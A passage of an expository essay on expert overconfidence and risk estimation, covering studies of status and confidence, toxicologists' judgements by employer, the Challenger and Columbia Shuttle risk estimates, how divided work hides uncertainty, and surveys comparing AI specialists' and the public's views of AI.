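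Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them, but their data are also compatible with a weak positive link between status and accuracy. The groups were small, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Nine of the twelve correlations were positive, and the average, weighted by group size, was about 0.18 for both the first and the second answers. If that average is right, status accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. A client who knew nothing else about two experts would have a slight reason to choose the more senior one, but the experts' answers to a few test questions could easily outweigh it.

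The results also give little support to the idea that rank makes people arrogant. Most participants rated themselves slightly lower than their peers rated them, and this gap narrowed as status rose. In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal after hearing other views, which is why the correlation there rose from −0.19 to 0.47. Ortega y Gasset and Laski would have expected the most senior people to ignore everyone else's answers. But the workshop had only 13 participants, so the change could easily be peculiar to that group.

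The researchers scored best guesses, so their results don't show whether senior experts also give ranges that are too narrow.

### How confidence earns rank

If people can't see who is accurate, they may go by who seems confident. Cameron Anderson, Sébastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy tested this in six studies for *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012). In one, they gave 242 business students a list of historical names, events and literary works and asked which they recognised. Some items, such as "Queen Shaddock", were made up. The students worked in project teams and rated their teammates' status at the end of the term. Those who had claimed to recognise the most made-up items had the highest status in their teams.

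A talkative student might both overclaim and win respect without one causing the other, so Anderson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they raised some people's confidence. These people gained status too. In another study, the researchers analysed video recordings to see what observers were responding to. Overconfident people spoke more often, sounded surer, offered more answers and seemed calm, and observers took this behaviour for competence.

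Two further studies tested the reverse effect and found that wanting status makes people more overconfident. Competition for promotion could therefore change how confident people are as well as who wins. The participants were mostly students doing short tasks or coursework, and engineers who have worked together for 15 years know much more about each other than a new project team does. The research also focused mainly on people overrating themselves relative to others, and it doesn't show that people with high status state risk estimates too precisely.

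Paid advice comes closer to what expert consultants do. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore ran experiments in which some participants sold advice to others. In one experiment, advisers competed for customers. In another, the researchers paired each adviser with one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and competition made them more so. Their overconfidence helped them sell.

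Crossing Wall Street's blog post *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes what appears to be the same research. Customers had to guess people's weights and could buy help from advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser favoured. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when customers could only accept or decline a single adviser's help.

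A customer in this market has some reason to prefer the confident adviser. If everyone reported their confidence honestly, an adviser who was 90% sure would be a better choice than one who was 50% sure. But an adviser who is 50% sure can just as easily claim to be 90% sure, and has a reason to do so. An honest adviser then loses customers unless she exaggerates as well. A government choosing among consultants to assess a dam could be in the same position if one firm puts the yearly chance of failure at exactly 1 in 10,000 and another says it lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The first firm looks more expert, even though the second may have given the better answer.

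The same preference could help to explain why the political experts whom the media sought out were the more overconfident ones in Tetlock's study.

### When the errors come out

Customers in the weight-guessing market could see which advisers had been wrong, which should make confidence a riskier strategy. Crossing Wall Street reports that in later rounds customers tended to avoid those advisers, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect.

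In *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) let group members find out how well an overconfident colleague had really done on a task. Across three studies, group members still saw the overconfident person positively.

Other experiments have found penalties for misplaced confidence. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Moore and Robert MacCoun showed that when feedback on accuracy was easy to get, people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Customers were also less willing to pay to see confident advisers' records, even though those advisers most needed checking.

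Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that the consequences of overconfidence depend on how people express it. People who had made overconfident claims in words lost their advantage after others learned how they had performed, and came out behind people who had been cautious. Those who had shown confidence only in their manner kept their advantage. Observers can't check a tone of voice against a result. A written probability is easier to check, which gives cautious experts some protection and overconfident ones a reason to avoid numbers.

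Moore took part in nearly all of these studies, so it would help if researchers unconnected with him repeated them. The results fit together, though. Errors hurt an overconfident expert if they are easy to see and clearly contradict something the expert said.

Errors also have to be frequent enough to distinguish an overconfident expert from a well-calibrated one. Suppose two advisers are each right 60% of the time, but one says she is 60% sure of every forecast and the other says he is 90% sure. Over five forecasts, he has a 34% chance of being right at least four times, so he may well look as good as he claims. Over 50 forecasts, his chance of being right at least 40 times is only about 0.2%. But a government that hires him to estimate the chance of a dam failing may never see even five results, and he may have finished a successful career before the first one arrives.

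### Toxicologists and their employers

Employers might influence what experts believe about a risk and how confidently they state it. Toxicologists offer a good test because companies, universities and governments all employ people with similar training. In the *Intuitive toxicology* survey, American toxicologists' answers differed by employer. In Slovic's later summary, those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

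Surveys in other countries found much the same. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, found that those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals and their use than academics. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the American survey in Canada and found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, sex and general view of the world. The Canadian finding is more troubling than a difference in attitudes, because a toxicologist's politics may reasonably affect how strictly she wants governments to regulate pesticides, but shouldn't affect what she thinks a study on rats has shown.

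There are three plausible reasons for the difference between employers, and each predicts something different about a toxicologist's career:

- **Self-selection.** People who already think most chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company. Industry recruits would then see less risk than academic recruits on their first day.
- **Incentive.** A company may reward scientists who find its products safe. A toxicologist's judgements would then shift after she joined and shift back after she left.
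- **Experience.** An industry toxicologist may test hundreds of compounds that turn out to be harmless at the doses workers meet, while an academic may study the few that are known to cause cancer. Their judgements would drift apart over the years, and a toxicologist who left industry would take her view of chemicals with her.

Each of the three surveys questioned people only once, so they can't separate these explanations. The Canadian result suggests that self-selection deserves attention, since an employer can't change a toxicologist's sex and probably has little effect on her worldview. If people with different outlooks prefer different employers, part of the difference would exist before they were hired.

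Nobody can assign toxicologists to employers at random, but Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 of them to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, using the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement.

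Self-selection and long experience can't explain that result, because the researchers assigned the sides. It shows that believing one works for someone can change a professional's estimate of risk within a single assignment. But courts are unusually adversarial, and a toxicologist in a company laboratory may feel less pressure to take a side. She may also have reasons not to understate a danger, since her employer could be sued if a product harms people.

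The differences between employers don't show which toxicologists were right, or that any of them were overconfident. But the British survey contains a hint of overconfidence. The toxicologists doubted that animal studies reliably predict effects on people, especially cancer, yet they were fairly confident that experts could assess human risks accurately. When they read technical summaries of the same animal studies, they disagreed considerably about whether the chemicals were toxic. Toxicologists often have no good human data on a chemical and have to rely on animal studies, so it is unclear what their confidence was based on.

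They may have meant something more modest by an accurate assessment. Regulators commonly take the highest dose that does animals no harm and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. If the highest harmless dose for rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, the limit for people would be 0.5. A toxicologist can be confident that 0.5 is safe without knowing whether people would start to fall ill at 5 or at 500. Her confidence in the limit would be reasonable, but the same confidence about the dose that causes harm would be excessive.

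### Scientists who talk to the public

In *Scientists Who Engage with Society Perform Better Academically* (2008), Pablo Jensen and colleagues found that scientists who were active outside research were also more active academically. They examined records of the publications, promotions, teaching, industry work and public activities of several thousand scientists at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation. The finding is the opposite of what we would expect if rank drew experts away from the public.

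Hans Peter Peters and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the same year. They surveyed biomedical researchers in five countries and found that those who dealt most with journalists tended to be productive and to hold leading positions. Most thought the good effects of these contacts outweighed the bad.

Neither study shows that engaging with the public makes someone a better scientist. Energetic people may do more of everything, and journalists and schools may prefer to invite people who are already well known. But this pattern would be unlikely if the profession strongly punished public work. Jensen and colleagues also looked at promotions directly and found that activities outside research had almost no effect on careers.

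Many scientists seem to expect public engagement to count against them. In a 2006 survey by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, 20% of scientists agreed that colleagues think less of scientists who engage with the public, and 64% said that the need to spend more time on research kept them from doing more public engagement. A researcher who spends ten evenings a year at public meetings may not hurt her chances of promotion, but if the French results hold elsewhere she won't improve them either, and she could have spent those evenings on a paper that would count.

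Abbott could also reply that giving a lecture isn't front-line work. A physicist who speaks at a science festival chooses her topic and can leave out anything she can't answer, so her work stays fairly pure, while a family doctor has to deal with whatever the patient brings. A better test of Abbott's argument would compare the careers of scientists who give lectures with those of scientists who spend as much time handling residents' complaints about a local plant.

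Counting public activities also doesn't measure how much a scientist learns from them. A toxicologist could give 20 school talks a year on how the body breaks down pesticides without learning that the parents worry about the factory next to the playground.

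## How does dividing the work hide uncertainty?

Nobody understands every part of a reactor, a missile or a spacecraft, so an estimate of its risk usually combines the work of many people. One group tests a valve, another models a fire, and someone else writes the summary that a minister reads. Each group can leave out doubts when it passes its results to the next. An organisation can therefore be overconfident even if each of its experts knows the limits of their own work.

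### The certainty trough

MacKenzie developed his idea of a certainty trough from research on American nuclear missiles. For his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed people who had designed, managed or argued about the missiles' guidance systems. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he proposes a curve for how trust in a technology varies with people's distance from it. He calls it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it.

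When people's uncertainty is plotted against their distance from the work that produces the knowledge, the curve starts fairly high, dips, and then climbs to its highest point. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems are at the start. People committed to the missile programme who use its results without producing them, such as programme managers and officers who plan targets, are in the dip. People who oppose the programme or favour a rival technology are at the far end.

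The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at a lagoon in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field. Guidance engineers knew how many corrections and judgements it took to turn the Pacific results into a figure for wartime accuracy. A targeting officer needed only the figure, which was the radius of a circle in which half the warheads should land. A paper on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie's remark that outsiders used doubts about the figure to argue for bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads.

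Doubts are hard to pass on. An engineer remembers which test runs she discarded and which gyroscope drifted, but her report has room only for an average and perhaps an error bar. The next reader doesn't know what to ask about, and he needs a number to do his own job. If his career depends on the programme, he also has little reason to look for problems. In *The Golem at Large*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch call this effect "distance lends enchantment", because technical debates look simpler from far away. They also argue that a test rarely settles a dispute, because nobody can be sure that the testers ran it properly without already knowing what the result should be. People who only read the results may never learn this, though it soon becomes clear to anyone who runs tests.

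Something similar has happened in climate science. Since 2007, researchers anywhere have been able to download the output of the world's main climate models. According to *Climate Models* (2022), a chapter in a book about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, this widened the gap between the models' developers and their users, who still treat the models as a "black box".

MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on interviews, with no numbers on its axes, though researchers have since looked for the same pattern among people who work on AI. His interviewees also had reasons to be careful about what they said. In Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, he recalls that people in the nuclear weapons complex worked under secrecy laws with harsh penalties, so anyone who spoke to him took a risk.

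The curve describes how sure people are, but showing overconfidence would also require knowing who was right, and nobody has fired these missiles in a nuclear war to find out. The engineers might have worried about errors too small to matter. The curve also combines distance from the laboratory and support for a rival weapon on one axis. A bomber enthusiast doubts missiles because of what he wants the government to buy, so moving him closer to the laboratory might not change his mind.

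### Makers who trust their models too much

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested MacKenzie's idea on climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) by observing and interviewing them and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. The models divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell at each time step.

Lahsen found it hard to distinguish the makers of a model from its users. A scientist who writes the code for clouds may take the code for the ocean from another laboratory, so she is a maker of one part of the model and a user of the rest. She would therefore belong at two different points on MacKenzie's curve.

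Lahsen also objects to the trough's implication that the people who produce a technology are the best judges of its accuracy. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot their models' faults. Modellers spend years on a model and build careers on it, and they can start to treat what happens in it as what happens in the world. An atmospheric scientist who works mainly with measurements has less invested in the model and more chances to notice its errors. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) lists this kind of attachment among the dangers of making models ever more detailed.

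Complexity may also help hide uncertainty. *Climate Models* cites philosophers who argue that the many interacting processes in these programs make it almost impossible to trace a feature of the simulated climate to one component. If they are right, even the person who wrote the cloud code can't easily tell whether it is the reason a simulated monsoon produces no rain.

None of this shows that climate projections are wrong. The same chapter notes that the models have reproduced the twentieth-century climate and projected global warming before anyone had detected it in observations. Lahsen's claim also covers only some makers and some users. Her findings and MacKenzie's can both be right if makers know of many small faults that users never hear about, but have trouble doubting the approach they have staked their careers on.

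### The odds of losing a Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather to close the gap in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

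For the main engines alone, he collected four estimates of the chance of failure.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, which oversaw the engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Management's figure fits MacKenzie's curve, but Rocketdyne's does not. The people who built the engines were over 30 times more confident than the NASA engineers who supervised them. Their confidence seems better explained by the attachment Lahsen described, or by a company's wish to speak well of its product.

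Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that would be at least one new kind of failure in 500 engine-missions, not counting known faults that engineers hadn't fixed. For the boosters, he cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials rejected this comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. On a crewed vehicle, they argued, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

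NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure, it would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to fix the rate exactly, but the whole 95% confidence interval, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, is far above the managers' figure. The engineers may also have been too optimistic. In 2011, NASA analysts used what the programme had learned to reassess the earliest flights and put their risk at about 1 in 10.

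The flight record is much weaker evidence about the engine estimates, because neither disaster began in the engines. If Rocketdyne's figure was right, 135 flights without a loss caused by the engines were almost certain, and if Marshall's was right, the chance was still 64%. So the most confident engineers in the table may have been correct, but we can't tell from the flights.

Feynman's samples were tiny. He wrote in a memoir that he had asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers answered 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager, after some pressing, gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman offered two explanations for figures like the manager's, only the second of which involves overconfidence. NASA may have wanted to reassure the people who funded it, or the managers may have believed the figure because they and their engineers communicated so badly.

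### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined NASA's records and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules and had believed the Shuttle was safe to fly. She attributed their belief to what she called the normalization of deviance and structural secrecy.

In normalization of deviance, people come to accept departures from their own standards as normal. The O-rings were not supposed to erode. When engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, they investigated, judged that it was limited and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and cleared the next flight. Later damage was sometimes worse. Each time, the engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable, and widened the range of damage they expected.

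In Feynman's example, hot gas on one flight eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. An engineer would say the bridge had failed, because it was designed to carry that load without cracking. Officials also relied on an erosion formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice as high as the formula's line and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been no surprise.

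He found the same drift in the engines. NASA at first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When turbine blades cracked, it limited their use to 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared, and so gave up the factor of two. Some people then proposed counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

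Getting used to a deviation can be reasonable. An engineer who has seen a harmless rattle on 10,000 flights should worry about it less than she did at first. NASA's mistake was to become too confident after too few flights. It had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last. Even if each had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there was a 29% chance that all 24 would return safely.

Structural secrecy means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from knowing what others know, even if nobody hides anything. Before each launch, the contractor reported to Marshall, and Marshall reported to officials further up. The briefings got shorter at each level and dealt mainly with what had changed since the last flight. Once engineers had classed erosion as an acceptable risk, it no longer counted as a change. In 1985, after serious damage to a seal, Marshall placed a formal constraint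 on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for launches had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Managers at Marshall challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves and withdrew the advice. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

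The engineers had a good case but had not assembled the evidence for it. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. The company already had these figures but had not compared the flights with damage to those without.

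Vaughan's account is more critical of engineers than Feynman's, because it describes the same specialists accepting erosion for years before some of them objected to the cold. Like Wynne's study of the Cumbrian sheep, it also began with a known disaster, so it can't show how often engineers accept an odd result and turn out to be right. Columbia at least provided a second case. Foam had broken off the Shuttle's fuel tank on most earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing.

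### What multiplication leaves out

In the Shuttle case people argued and changed rules. Uncertainty can also disappear through arithmetic alone, with every group reporting honestly.

A hypothetical chemical plant has three safeguards against a gas leak: an alarm, a shut-off valve and a water spray. A different team looks after each. Each team's best estimate is that its safeguard will fail in 1 in 100 emergencies, but it gives that rate only a 50% chance of being right. It sees a 25% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10 and a 25% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Head office asks each team for one number, and all three send their best estimate. Head office multiplies the three numbers and announces that all the safeguards will fail together in one emergency in a million.

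The table shows how the answer changes as head office puts back what the teams knew, or could have told it.

| What the calculation includes | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Three best estimates | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each team's uncertainty, with unrelated errors | 1 in 36,000 |
| Each team's uncertainty, with errors in the same direction | 1 in 4,000 |
| The above, and a power cut that disables everything in 1 emergency in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |

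The second row is higher because a failure rate of 1 in 10 raises each team's average expectation far more than a rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it. That average is about 3%, not 1%. Multiplying three such figures gives 1 in 36,000.

The third row assumes that all the teams took their failure rates from the same manufacturer's handbook. If the handbook is too optimistic, all three safeguards are worse than expected at once. There is a 25% chance of this, in which case every rate is 1 in 10 and the chance of a triple failure is 1 in 1,000. That possibility accounts for nearly all of the total probability.

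The power cut matters most, although no team made a mistake by leaving it out. The alarm team is responsible for the alarms, and the electricians are responsible for the power supply. The final figure is 1,250 times the one head office announced.

Dividing the work can also make an estimate too high. If each team had rounded its rate up to 1 in 50 to be safe, head office's answer would have been eight times as high as with the best estimates. Cautious assumptions inflated estimates this way in parts of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

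Agreement can also look like stronger evidence than it is when the results share a cause. The sixth round of the project that compares climate models used over 100 models from 49 groups. *Climate Models* warns that a result common to many of them may come from a shared error, because groups exchange ideas and code and build on older versions. If many models share a weak treatment of clouds, for example, they aren't independent checks on it.

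### The problem of many hands

Nobody at the chemical plant had the job of thinking about the power cut. If gas escaped, each team could truthfully say its own estimate had been reasonable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

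Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed to a problem and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who should have found out. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may not have known about the problem and may have had little power to change it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who protested the same as the person who ignored her.

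Structural secrecy makes that last test hard to apply. The officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the engineers' objections, and whether they should have known depends on what they could reasonably expect to learn from the reviews. A Marshall manager could say that the contractor had signed its approval, and the contractor's managers could point out that NASA made the final decision.

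Dividing the work also affects what people look for before an accident. The valve team will get into trouble if its valve sticks, but probably not if it fails to ask whether the valve and the alarm share a power cable. Asking also takes time from work that its managers do check. Making one person answerable for the total would give that person a reason to ask, but it would help less if they received only three numbers and had no authority to question the teams.

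### When divided work catches errors

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work but seldom have serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. All of these divide their work into very small parts, and the researchers argued that this helps keep them safe, because people watch each other's work as well as their own.

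On an aircraft carrier, several people follow each landing from different places, and even a junior sailor on the deck can stop flight operations if he sees something wrong. In one often-told story from this research, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew. At NASA, a report of a loose tool would have had to pass through several reviews.

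The psychologist Karl Weick and the management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew together much of this work. The conditions that these researchers name include the following:

- Leaders put safety ahead of output and pay for spare people and equipment.
- Staff treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones, and distrust simple explanations for them.
- The organisation rewards people who report errors, including their own.
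- In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.
- People train constantly and keep track of what is actually happening in operations, not only of the plan.

NASA's seal reviews met few of these conditions, but Feynman found that the Shuttle programme's work on flight software came close. One group wrote the software and tested it piece by piece. A separate group then looked for faults in it, as a suspicious customer would. Any error found at that stage counted as serious, and the programmers traced its origin to avoid repeating it. Such errors had turned up only about six times.

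Multiple checks work only if the checkers are independent. Suppose two inspectors each catch 90% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if they use the same checklist, and it omits 5% of the faults that occur, over 5% will get past both, even though each inspector still catches 90% overall. A third inspector with the same checklist would barely help.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody foresees and so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Adding safeguards makes such a system even more complicated. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. In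 one of his cases, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if they had, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

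The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know whether less safe ones have the same habits. They also studied how often things went wrong, not whether anyone could state the odds correctly. A carrier crew, like a weather forecaster, gets quick feedback because it handles thousands of landings a year, whereas the Shuttle flew nine times in its busiest year. People who assess rare disasters can't learn as much from experience, so they need an independent group to look for faults on paper.

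A group like that is easy to cut. Feynman reported that NASA managers had recently suggested reducing the software tests because the tests were expensive and, given the software's good record, seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

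## How far apart are AI specialists and the public?

Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) expect far more good from it than the public does. But the two groups worry about many of the same harms, and most people in both think the government will regulate AI too little.

For the best-known comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center asked both groups many of the same questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) compared researchers' answers with existing surveys of the UK public in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked German adults and academics to rate 71 statements about what AI might do, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), whose results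 O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped scientists and lay people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI.

| Study | Date | Who counted as an expert | Public sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August to October 2024 | 1,013 people in the US who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences | 5,410 US adults |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of recent AI papers in an online archive, from about 90 countries | UK adults, surveyed separately in 2023 |
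| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 scientists who were the contact authors of AI papers | A separate public survey |
| Brauner and colleagues | Published 2024 | 119 academics with more than a year in AI and at least basic knowledge of it, mostly in Germany | About 1,100 German adults |

The people counted as experts in these studies vary widely. In Pew's sample, 40% were students, and 68% had worked on AI for less than ten years. In Brauner and colleagues' study of 119 academics, only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they had basic knowledge or were well informed. Most of the experts in the Pew and UCL samples worked at universities or research organisations. Neither study reports separate results for the people who build the most powerful models, whose judgement matters most for the claim about overconfidence.

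Most of the experts the researchers invited did not reply. About 12% took part in Pew's survey, and the UCL team analysed answers from about 4% of the 99,516 authors it invited. Experts with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but this is unlikely to have created the gap. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If the true share among experts were also 17%, optimists would have to have been about six times as likely to reply as other experts to produce Pew's result.

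### Benefits, harms and regulation

Here are some of Pew's results. The questions about AI's effects concern the next 20 years.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
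| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More concerned that the government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

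The experts and the public differ most about AI's benefits. They barely differ on some harms, and the experts were more pessimistic about elections, with 61% expecting AI to have a negative effect, compared with 50% of the public. This suggests that AI specialists are not complacent about everything they work on. The pattern seems similar to that in the nanotechnology surveys, in which scientists were optimistic about benefits but took particular hazards seriously.

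The UCL survey found a similar contrast. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Yet when both groups picked possible negative impacts from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was worse customer service for the public and reduced social interaction for researchers.

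Experts and the public can agree on the order of harms without being equally worried. Brauner and colleagues found a very high correlation, 0.86, between the two groups' average verdicts on the 71 statements, but a correlation does not measure differences in overall level. If the public had rated every statement exactly 20 points lower than the experts did, the correlation would have been a perfect 1. The experts were in fact about 16 points more favourable on average, on a scale from −100 to +100.

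Bao and colleagues' results also count against a simple division into optimists and pessimists. They classed 41% of scientists and 21% of the public as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of scientists and 4% of the public were simply positive. A scientist who thinks AI will both cure diseases and help people make weapons would count as ambivalent, but a survey that asked only for her overall verdict might record her as an optimist.

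The agreement on regulation may hide differences too. Pew asked whether the government would go too far or not far enough, not what it should do. An expert who wants safety tests for new models and a cashier who wants limits on automatic tills would both answer "not far enough". But majorities of both groups, 55% of experts and 59% of the public, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

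### The disagreement about jobs

Pew found that 64% of the public but only 39% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Much of this gap disappeared when Pew asked about particular occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. The experts were far more pessimistic about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and somewhat more so about lawyers, while the public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors. On average across the ten occupations in the survey, 45% of each group expected fewer jobs.

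Part of this agreement arises only because the public chose "not sure" much more often. Without those answers, the averages would be about 55% for the public and 48% for the experts. That gap of about seven points is still small compared with the gap on jobs overall, which is more than 30 points when calculated the same way.

The experts may expect new kinds of work to replace the old. In the survey, 19% of them thought AI would lead to more jobs overall, compared with 5% of the public. The ten occupations may also be unlike the rest of the economy. Either way, the groups seem to disagree more about what happens after AI takes jobs than about which jobs it will take. What happens then depends on wages, new businesses and government policy, and knowing how a language model works is of limited help in predicting those. The experts' greater optimism about jobs therefore deserves less deference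 than their views on what AI can do.

Each group's views may also reflect how its members expect AI to affect them. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since a machine-learning graduate can expect demand for her skills, while a call-centre worker may lose his job to AI.

### A misleading comparison

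Among AI experts, 56% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public, a gap of 39 points. In 2024, 47% of experts and 11% of the public said they were "more excited than concerned" about AI, a gap of 36 points. Some reports mix the two questions, comparing the 56% of experts who expect a positive effect with the roughly 10% of American adults who are more excited than concerned, which gives a gap of about 46 points.

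Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. About half were in neither group, since a third expected good and bad in equal measure and 16% were unsure.

Americans have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about it in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in late 2022 to 40% in 2024. That worry rose along with exposure does not fit a simple deficit model, although hearing about AI isn't the same as understanding it. According to Brauner and colleagues, Pew reported in 2023 that only a small percentage of Americans could accurately identify AI in everyday situations.

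Only a third of American adults said in 2024 that they had used a chatbot, compared with 98% of experts. Among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Experts may be better at using chatbots, or may do more work that chatbots can help with, such as writing code. They may also be fonder of the technology because they have built their careers on it.

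### Men, women and employers

Men made up 74% of Pew's expert sample and were more optimistic than the women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did.

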